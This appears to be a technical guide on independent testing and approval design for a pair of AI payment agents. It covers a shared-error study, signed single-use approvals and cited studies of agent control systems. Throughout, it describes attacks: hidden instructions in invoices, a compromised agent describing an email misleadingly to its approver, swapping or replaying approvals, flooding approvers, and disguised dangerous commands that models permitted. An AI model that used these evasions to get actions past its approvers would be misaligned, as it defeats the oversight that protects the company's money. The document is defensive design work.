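The second run, with nothing changed, shows how much the results vary between identical runs. The new prompt does little better than that unchanged run. The new model removes 11 joint misses and adds 5, but 16 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in five, so the improvement may be luck. Looking up the supplier record removes 25 and adds 2, which would almost never happen by chance. This company should give the approver its own source before paying for a second model.

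Which change helps more depends on the mix of requests. If most of the 500 had involved badly worded contracts, the supplier record would have helped very little and the other model might have helped more. The reviewer should therefore break down the joint misses by type of request. After each change, the reviewer also needs to check how many genuine requests the approver refuses, because an approver can reduce joint misses just by refusing more often.

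Changing one item at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the letter and the note in shared memory are each enough to convince the approver. Removing either one leaves the other, so neither removal reduces the joint misses. If no single change helps, the reviewer should try removing two items together.

### Why random errors don't measure resistance to an attacker

Let m(x) be the probability that both agents miss a particular bad request x. A test on randomly chosen bad requests estimates the average of m(x), but a thief looks for a request with a high m(x). If one forged letter in a thousand fools both agents every time, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average, and a test of 300 requests will probably not include it. A thief who finds that letter can use it repeatedly.

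For this reason, the 6.4% joint miss rate in our example is not the probability that an attack will succeed. Real attackers revise what fails, as Paul and Nandy did with their injected texts. Reid and colleagues warn against treating a lack of observed failures as evidence that none exist. To find rare failures, they recommend adversarial tests rather than many repetitions under normal conditions.

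The company therefore needs a separate exercise in which skilled people who know the design try to get a bad payment through, changing their approach after each failure. They should be free to use the documents, the shared memory and the orchestrator's messages. One success proves that a route exists. If they fail, the company learns only that these people couldn't find one in the time they had, and it can't calculate an upper limit on the risk from that.

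### Who should run the test

The developer who wrote both prompts is the wrong person to write the 500 requests, because if they have misunderstood the rule on delivery charges, they will repeat the mistake in the expected answers. An annex to the 2004 edition of IEEE standard 1012, on checking software, divides a checker's independence into three kinds (IEEE, 2005). IEEE (2025) has since replaced that edition, but the division is still useful here.

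- **Technical independence:** the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem. They also use their own tools, or test any shared tools for errors that could hide faults.
- **Managerial independence:** the checkers choose what to test, how and when, and report to management without needing the developers' approval.
- **Financial independence:** the developers don't control the checkers' budget.

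For payment agents, internal audit or an outside firm could meet all three. Any model that helps with the test also needs to be technically independent. If the model behind both agents also writes the bad requests, it may leave out the kinds of mistake it can't recognise.

*Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a committee's report on the Space Shuttle's software published by National Academies Press, describes "embedded" checkers who work beside the developers, use the same checklists and report to the same managers. The committee considered them barely independent. An approver built from the initiator's template and run by the same orchestrator is in much the same position.

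Independence can slow feedback. The US Air Force told the committee that the further checkers were from the developers, the longer their findings took to arrive. A company could let the developers run their own tests every day and have the independent reviewer run a separate set before launch and after major changes.

### Evidence to keep

An auditor who examines the $48,000 payment a year later can't rerun the test, because the vendor may have withdrawn the model by then. The auditor should therefore obtain and keep:

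- the dependency table, with its date and the configuration record behind each cell
- the answer for each shared item on whether it can release a payment alone, with the reasons
- all the test requests, genuine and bad, with the expected decisions and the names of the people who settled them
- the versions of the models, prompts, tools, workflow and permissions
- everything each agent received and decided in every run, including refusals, and what the payment system then did
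- the pass mark, with proof that the company set it before the test
- the counts in the two-by-two table, the confidence intervals and the results of each single change
- the adversarial testers' report, including the attempts that failed

The agents' written explanations can go in the file too, but they are weak evidence because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. If a model marked any of the results, the file also needs a comparison of the model's marks with human marks on a sample of the same cases.

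### When to test again

Reid and colleagues say that an agent needs retesting after any software update, and that changing a prompt's wording or adding a tool effectively makes it a different agent. But not every change requires the whole assessment.

New owners, administrators, servers, credentials or deployment arrangements can create a single-element cut set without affecting either agent's accuracy. After such a change, the reviewer can update the table and search for cut sets again.

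The company should rerun the bad requests when any of these changes for either agent:

- the model or its version
- the prompt or the payment rules it describes
- the tools, documents or records the agent uses
- what the orchestrator asks, sends or does with the answer
- what the agents may write to or read from shared memory

A vendor may not announce every update, so the company can run the same 50 requests every week and repeat the full test if the results change more than they usually do between runs.

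The company should add test requests to cover new kinds of payment, new kinds of fraud and any joint miss in live use. It should also replace some of the old requests each time, because developers who have seen the 32 that got through can write instructions for exactly those cases. The pair will then score better on the old test even if it handles unfamiliar invoices no better.

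## Designing an approval that one component cannot produce alone

The company in our example failed its assessment because an administrator, the deployment pipeline and the shared prompt template could each get a payment released. It can fix this by separating the two agents further, but every step takes money and staff time. The table compares four designs for approving the $48,000 payment.

| Design | Single compromise that can still release a payment | Shared error that still gets through | Main cost |
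|---|---|---|---|
| One blueprint, one orchestrator | Blueprint credential, orchestrator, administrator, pipeline | Forged letter, misread contract | Almost none |
| Two credentials, one orchestrator | Orchestrator, administrator, pipeline | Forged letter, misread contract | A second credential and server |
| Two orchestrators, and a payment system that requires both approvals | Administrator or pipeline that serves both agents, payment system | Forged letter, misread contract | A second workflow and changes to the payment system |
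| The same, with separate administrators, evidence and models | Payment system | Misread contract (less often), mistake in the payment policy | A second team and more delayed invoices |

With one blueprint and one orchestrator, the company maintains a single credential and a single workflow. If the initiator follows an instruction hidden in an invoice, the separate identities still stop it from releasing its own draft. But anyone who steals the blueprint's credential can draft and release the $48,000 payment alone. This design is good enough if a person gives the real second approval and the approver agent only screens out obvious mistakes.

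If the approver has its own blueprint, and that blueprint's credential is kept on treasury's server, a thief who steals the initiator's credential can create drafts but can't release them. That is a large gain for one more server. However, someone who can edit the orchestrator can still resubmit the forged invoice with a new explanation until the approver accepts it.

The company can remove that power by having payables run the initiator and treasury run the approver, each on its own server with its own orchestrator. The payment system calls treasury whenever a draft appears, and pays only when it has an approval from each side. Someone who takes over payables' orchestrator can then produce only a draft. If the two servers also have separate secrets and networks, the agents no longer share a trust boundary as Microsoft defines it. An Agent ID Administrator could still act as both agents,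 and a shared pipeline could replace both programs.

An intruder in treasury's half is more dangerous than one in payables' half. The intruder in treasury doesn't need access to payables, because anyone can email an invoice, and the initiator will draft the payment if it is convincing. Once the approver is compromised, only the initiator's judgement protects the company.

Two orchestrators need two groups of people who understand them. The payment system also has to check two approvals, and many probably can't. In that case the company can put a small gateway program in front of the payment system to check both approvals, and give only the gateway the credential that moves money. Whoever administers the gateway can then pay anyone, so neither payables nor treasury should run it.

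The last design in the table gives the two agents different administrators. An Agent ID Administrator's power covers a whole Entra tenant, so this requires either a second tenant with its own blueprint or a signing key for the approver that Entra doesn't control. The approver itself fetches the supplier's bank details, the purchase order and the delivery record. It also runs on a model that shares fewer mistakes with the initiator's model in the company's own tests.

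The forged letter now fails, but a thief could still change the supplier record first, and both agents could still misread the delivery clause.

This design needs two teams of administrators, perhaps a second vendor contract, and new tests whenever either model changes. Repairs take longer because no single administrator can fix both agents. When a supplier actually changes banks, its invoice must wait for a phone call.

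A small company may find it cheaper to have a person approve the riskiest payments. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends using fixed rules to choose which requests go to a person, because text in a request could cause a model to rate it as low risk. One simple rule would be to send a person any payment whose bank details have changed. In one of AWS's patterns, the person clicks in an approval application that holds the credential needed to continue the workflow. Whoever controls that application could presumably approve payments in any employee's name, so the company should check who can control it, as it does for the agents.

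### Binding the approval to one payment

Two orchestrators help only if the payment system can tell exactly what treasury approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for an approval that protects against a compromised agent. The agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must apply only to the exact action that follows. The paper notes that European payment rules already require something similar for bank customers. The code a customer enters must be linked to the amount and payee shown on the screen, and it stops working if either changes.

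A program can link an approval to a payment with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the payment's details. If one digit of the account number changes, so does the digest. Kodathala and colleagues use SHA-256 digests, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different payments with the same one. The approver's software signs the digest with a private key. The payment system checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to create signatures.

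Kodathala and colleagues designed their protocol for a person with a phone. Adapted to the two payment agents, it works like this:

1. The initiator submits a draft, and the payment system stores it.
2. The payment system writes out every field that affects the payment, including the payee, account number, amount, currency, date and invoice number. It uses a fixed order and format, so that "$48,000" and "48000.00" don't give different digests for the same payment. It then computes h = SHA-256(payment).
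3. It sends treasury the draft, an approval number and a nonce, which is a random number that it never uses again.
4. The approver checks the draft against its own records. If it accepts, treasury's software computes h from the draft the approver checked, and signs c = SHA-256(purpose, h, approval number, nonce).
5. Just before paying, the payment system computes h again from the payment it is about to send and rebuilds c. It checks the signature and confirms that the approval hasn't expired.
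6. In one indivisible step, it marks the approval as used and sends the money.

The items inside c need labels or fixed positions. If the software joined them without either, approval number 12 followed by 345 would look the same as approval number 123 followed by 45, and one signature would be valid for both.

If someone changes the account number after treasury has approved the draft, the payment system computes a different h in step 5 and rejects the payment. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes the same rule for bank transfers, requiring a new decision if the beneficiary account changes. *Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes holding a payment file that needs two approvers until both approvals refer to the same digest. Our company could do this by having payables' software sign h too.

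The signature proves that someone used treasury's key, not that the approver read the invoice carefully. The model should therefore never handle the key or retype the payment. It can answer yes or no, and if the answer is yes, ordinary code on treasury's server can build c and sign it. Anyone who can run their own code on that server can still sign anything.

A signature made with a private key is also better evidence than a record made with a secret that several components share. Kodathala's earlier system made its records with a shared key, so an outsider couldn't use them to prove who had approved an action. An auditor with treasury's public key can check the approval of the $48,000 payment without trusting either department.

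None of this works if an agent can pay by another route. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which also ties approvals to a digest, only one component can reach the interface that carries out the action. If the agent's software could reach it too, it could ignore the approval. The system in *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) goes further and requires the approval itself, rather than the agent's identity, as the credential. A payment system that did this would check only for a valid approval of the specific payment, rather than whether the account may release payments.

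### What fails if the approver sees only a description

Suppose the initiator describes the payment as "the usual supplier's March invoice, $48,000" and submits a draft with a thief's account number. If treasury's approval covers only that description, the payment system has no approved account number to compare with the draft.

Kodathala and colleagues tested a similar trick on 15 current language models acting as approvers. A user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, but the agent was compromised and added a hidden copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description of it, which didn't mention the copy, but all 15 refused when they read a card that a separate program had built from the actual email.

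Across all the attacks in that test, the models caught 30% without the card and 98% with it. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials. The researchers were testing their own design, but the gap is large and fits the explanation that an approver can't object to something it isn't shown.

An approver can sign the right digest after reading the wrong text. Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a payment to the payee's identifier, but Kodathala and colleagues found that its sample approval card displays a name the merchant chooses, so two payees can look the same to the approver. Treasury's approver should see the account number from the stored draft, whatever name appears beside it.

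In these experiments, approving on a separate phone brought no measurable improvement over approving through a confirmation displayed by trusted code on the agent's own computer. A phone would presumably help if an intruder controlled that computer, but a company with a limited budget should first make sure that the agent doesn't write what the approver reads.

AWS warns that people who see only the proposed action tend to approve it automatically, and recommends also showing them the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. That recommendation conflicts somewhat with the advice to keep the agent's explanation away from the approver. Kodathala and colleagues' card hides the explanation until the approver opens it, and labels it as untrusted. For an invoice, the approver could see the draft and the supplier record first, and the initiator's explanation afterwards.

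### What fails if an approval works twice

If the payment system doesn't mark approvals as used, anyone who can resend the release request can pay the $48,000 again.

Jing ran into both kinds of failure while building a control system for agents that run commands on a computer. In an early version, the approval covered a description of the operation but not the file that would run, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved and then swap it. Two of seven real attempts deleted a decoy file, and after a repair none did. A later version let people reuse approvals and blocked only 77.8% of the attempts. When each approval could be used only once, the system blocked them all.

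Many tools for building agents have similar gaps. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them, some with more than one approval mechanism. In four of the eight mechanisms where they could measure it, the action could be changed after approval. In five mechanisms, the only record that an approval had been used was in the saved state of the agent's run, so restoring an older copy made the approval valid again. According to their reading of the tools' interfaces, none of the ten produces a signed approval that an outsider can verify. A careful team can close many of these gaps, but it has to do so itself.

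The payment system should therefore record that an approval has been used, in a place that the people who run the agents can't restore or edit. It also has to handle two copies of a request that arrive at the same moment, because it will pay twice if it checks both copies before marking the approval as used. *Agenra* (2026) proves that every protected action uses up an unused permit for that exact action, but the proof assumes that the system handles requests one at a time and that none can bypass the check.

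A single-use approval might work again if the log loses the entry marking it as used. Jing's results suggest that a design relying on such a log needs testing for this. The log lost 9.7% of its entries when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.3% when eight did. Locking the log during each write reduced the loss to zero.

Even if each approval works only once, the initiator can draft the same invoice again next month and the approver may accept it again, so the company still needs a check for duplicates. It also needs a limit on the number of requests, because in Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, an agent that flooded a simulated human approver with requests got a harmful one through 45% to 60% of the time, even with their full design.

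### Jing's 313 test cases

Jing also measured how much protection a control system like this provides. In the design, an agent proposes an action, a program with fixed rules judges it, another program runs it, and a fourth component reviews the log afterwards. The 313 cases comprise:

- 54 normal tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files
- 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation
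- 31 attempts to alter an action after approval, or to forge or reuse an approval
- 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file

Jing compared eight versions of the system, from one that ran everything to one with every protection. The main results cover the 117 disguised operations that could have run.

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No control | 98.3% |
| Rules that match text in the command | 43.6% |
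| Full control system | 30.8% |
| Full control system with the operating system's sandbox | 7.7% |

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files a program can change, whatever command it uses. The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that the full control system had let through. Jing therefore attributes much of the final gain to the computer on which the agent runs, not to the separation of duties. Checking the exact file before running it made no difference to the disguised attacks, but the system then blocked 90.3% of changes made after approval, up from 61.3%. For a payment, the equivalent of the sandbox is a network and permissions set up so that the initiator cannot send money outside the approval process.

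The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 succeeded, or 7.6%. The simulation had also predicted five successes among these attacks, but all five were different from the ones that actually succeeded, so the similar rates are less reassuring than they look.

The complete system also blocked 6 of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 22%. The fixed rules blocked none. The sandbox blocked the six tasks, largely because its list of permitted folders was narrower than the one in the rules. Our company could have the same problem if treasury and the payment system applied different payment limits.

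To test whether instructions alone would work, Jing told three models to require explicit approval for dangerous actions and had each judge 150 cases five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. Claude Opus 5 permitted 53 of the 59 disguised operations in a majority of its five answers, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash permitted 56, and GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59.

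These figures understate the models' caution because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent would answer its own request. If a person had to answer, fewer operations would have gone ahead. The models refused very few normal tasks, but this comparison is also rough because they were tested on only a sample of the cases.

The models were also inconsistent. At their least random setting, five judgements of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. Fixed code should therefore do every check it can, such as comparing account numbers, and the model should judge only what the code can't.

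Jing's paper is a single-author preprint based on tests of one Windows computer. It excludes collusion between agents, and in the system it describes, fixed rules give the approval instead of a second model. The paper is good evidence for checking actions outside the model and for requiring approvals to match exact content, but it doesn't show whether two agents under one orchestrator judge a payment independently.

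### How L3M divides writing, approving and executing

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running agents that separates three duties. One party writes something, another approves the exact text, and a third runs it. The paper's simplest example is a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program. An agent can write one, but only a human can approve it. L3M then stores a digest of the file and the scripts it calls. If the agent changes a single character, L3M refuses to run the file until a human approves it again.

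The payment agents could use the same division, with the initiator writing the draft, treasury approving its digest and the payment system making the payment. L3M can run an approved Makefile any number of times as long as the file doesn't change. That is convenient for software, but a payment approval would have to work only once, because reusing it would send the money again.

L3M enforces some of its divisions on every agent. An agent can give permissions to agents it creates, but never to itself. Only a human can approve a Makefile or publish the instructions that several agents load. An agent that writes a message to another group of agents can't also deliver it.

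L3M allows other divisions but doesn't require them. A company can have one agent build a program and another run it, or give one agent access to private files and another access to the network. The builder and the runner are the closest match to an initiator and an approver, but because that division is optional, installing L3M wouldn't separate the company's payment agents. Someone would still have to create them with different permissions.

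The enforced divisions have limits too. The researchers wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved properties of many individual checks but don't claim a proof for the whole system. A human can give an agent a permission called "wild", which lets it run commands outside any sandbox. The agent could then edit its own permissions, and only a review of the command could prevent this.

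Another optional pattern limits what a hidden instruction can do but doesn't prevent wrong answers. A temporary agent with no permissions reads an untrusted page and may answer only yes, no or unclear. A hidden instruction on the page can then affect only which of the three answers comes back, which is at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. This is excellent protection for an agent that could otherwise do many harmful things, but if the question is whether to pay the invoice, a wrong "yes" still costs $48,000.

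L3M also has a second model review risky commands. Eisenach and colleagues say the permissions are the security boundary, not this review. In their test on 37 programming tasks, the review added about 2.6 model calls and typically 8.6 seconds to each reviewed command, and the agents' success rate didn't measurably change.

The reviewer initially accepted about two thirds of the commands. When it objected, the agent could defend the command, and after about nine in ten of these defenses the reviewer called the command safe. These were ordinary tasks, so most of the objections were probably unnecessary. But a payment approver shouldn't allow such a defense, because an initiator fooled by a forged letter could then argue for the payment.

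### Agents that share a cloud, a vendor or an employer

Even the most separated design in the table may not make the agents fully independent. Both may run in the same cloud, under the same identity provider and on models from the same vendor, and the people who administer them may have the same employer.

The objection would also rule out every two-person control that companies use today. NIST's dual authorization requires two authorised individuals, who can work for the same employer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which applies dual authorization to the protection of AI models, says the control's purpose is to reduce the risk from one compromised person. A company needs a different control, such as an outside auditor, for the case where a chief executive orders two employees to approve a bad payment.

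A claim of independence has to name the failures it covers. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) includes this in its definition, under which a check is independent of a particular group of people and systems, for a particular action. The number of components is irrelevant if one party controls them all. The paper is an unreviewed preprint from a security company, but the definition is useful without the company's products.

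Here is how our company might apply it to what its agents share.

| Shared item and failure | Effect on the $48,000 payment | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud stops working | No money leaves | Accept it |
| An administrator of the company's cloud account runs code on both servers | The administrator can draft and release | Use two accounts with different administrators |
| A dishonest employee of the cloud provider gets into both servers | The employee may be able to draft and release | State that the claim excludes this, or keep the approver's key with another provider |
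| An identity administrator gets tokens for both agents | The administrator can draft and release | Use two tenants, or keep the approver's key outside the identity system |
| A model update makes both agents misread the same clause | Both may pass the overcharge | Repeat the test after each update, and try another model |
| A manager orders both teams to cooperate | The payment goes out unless someone refuses | Send records to an auditor whom the manager doesn't control |

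The company could then claim that no single employee, stolen credential or program outside the payment system can both create and release a payment. It would state that this claim doesn't cover the cloud provider, the payment system's administrators or two employees who cooperate. An auditor can test this claim, but not a claim that the agents are simply "independent".

The objection does show how a company could cheat, by listing only the failures it has already dealt with. The list should start with the reasons for requiring a second approval, which for payments are dishonest insiders, stolen credentials, forged documents and honest mistakes. Someone outside payables and treasury should agree to the list.

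The list also has to cover repairs and emergencies. Wu and colleagues analysed their own company's protocol and found that carrying out an action ordinarily takes five separately controlled parties, but three are enough after someone replaces a certificate. Treasury's approver could have the same weakness if one administrator can issue a new signing key when the old one is lost.

### The minimum separation

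For control dependence, the company can apply four tests from Wu and colleagues to every person and program that can make the initiator act. The separation fails if any of them, alone, can:

- change the approver's rules, code or key
- supply everything the approver needs in order to say yes
- turn off the requirement for approval
- send the payment by a route that avoids the approver

An initiator may control all the information an approver relies on, which is easy to overlook. This happens, for example, if the initiator writes the supplier notes and the approver checks account numbers only against them. At least one fact that the approver needs must therefore come from a record that the initiator's side can't write to. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking where each field of an action came from. Under such a rule, the payment system could accept an invoice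 number from an email but require the account number to come from the supplier record.

Control therefore requires at least the two-orchestrator design, with separate administrators, separate control over changes to each agent, and one source of evidence that payables can't edit. The payment system must call the approver itself, check that the approval is for the exact payment, accept each approval only once, and block a refused payment until an authorised person reopens it. The agents can run on the same model and in the same cloud, as long as nobody in the company can control both there.

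No arrangement of servers and models guarantees that the agents will make different mistakes, so the minimum requirement for error dependence includes a test. The approver needs information or a method that can reveal each type of bad request the second approval is supposed to stop. When tested on known bad requests, it must also catch enough of those the initiator misses to stay within a limit the company set beforehand.

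The cost of the mistakes can help set that limit. Suppose the initiator passes 20 bad invoices a year, averaging $48,000 each, or $960,000 in total. An approver that misses 53% of them, as in the earlier example, lets through about $509,000, while one that misses 20% lets through $192,000. The better approver is worth up to $317,000 more a year, less the cost of delaying more genuine invoices. This calculation works for mistakes and ordinary fraud, but not for a thief who studies the agents and looks for invoices both will accept.

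The requirement depends on the type of request. For forged bank details, an approver on the same model may be enough if it looks up the supplier record itself. For the badly worded delivery clause, both agents already have the right document, so fetching another copy of the contract won't help. The company can try a different model as the approver, and if that also misses too many of the initiator's misreadings, a person who understands the contract should approve those invoices.
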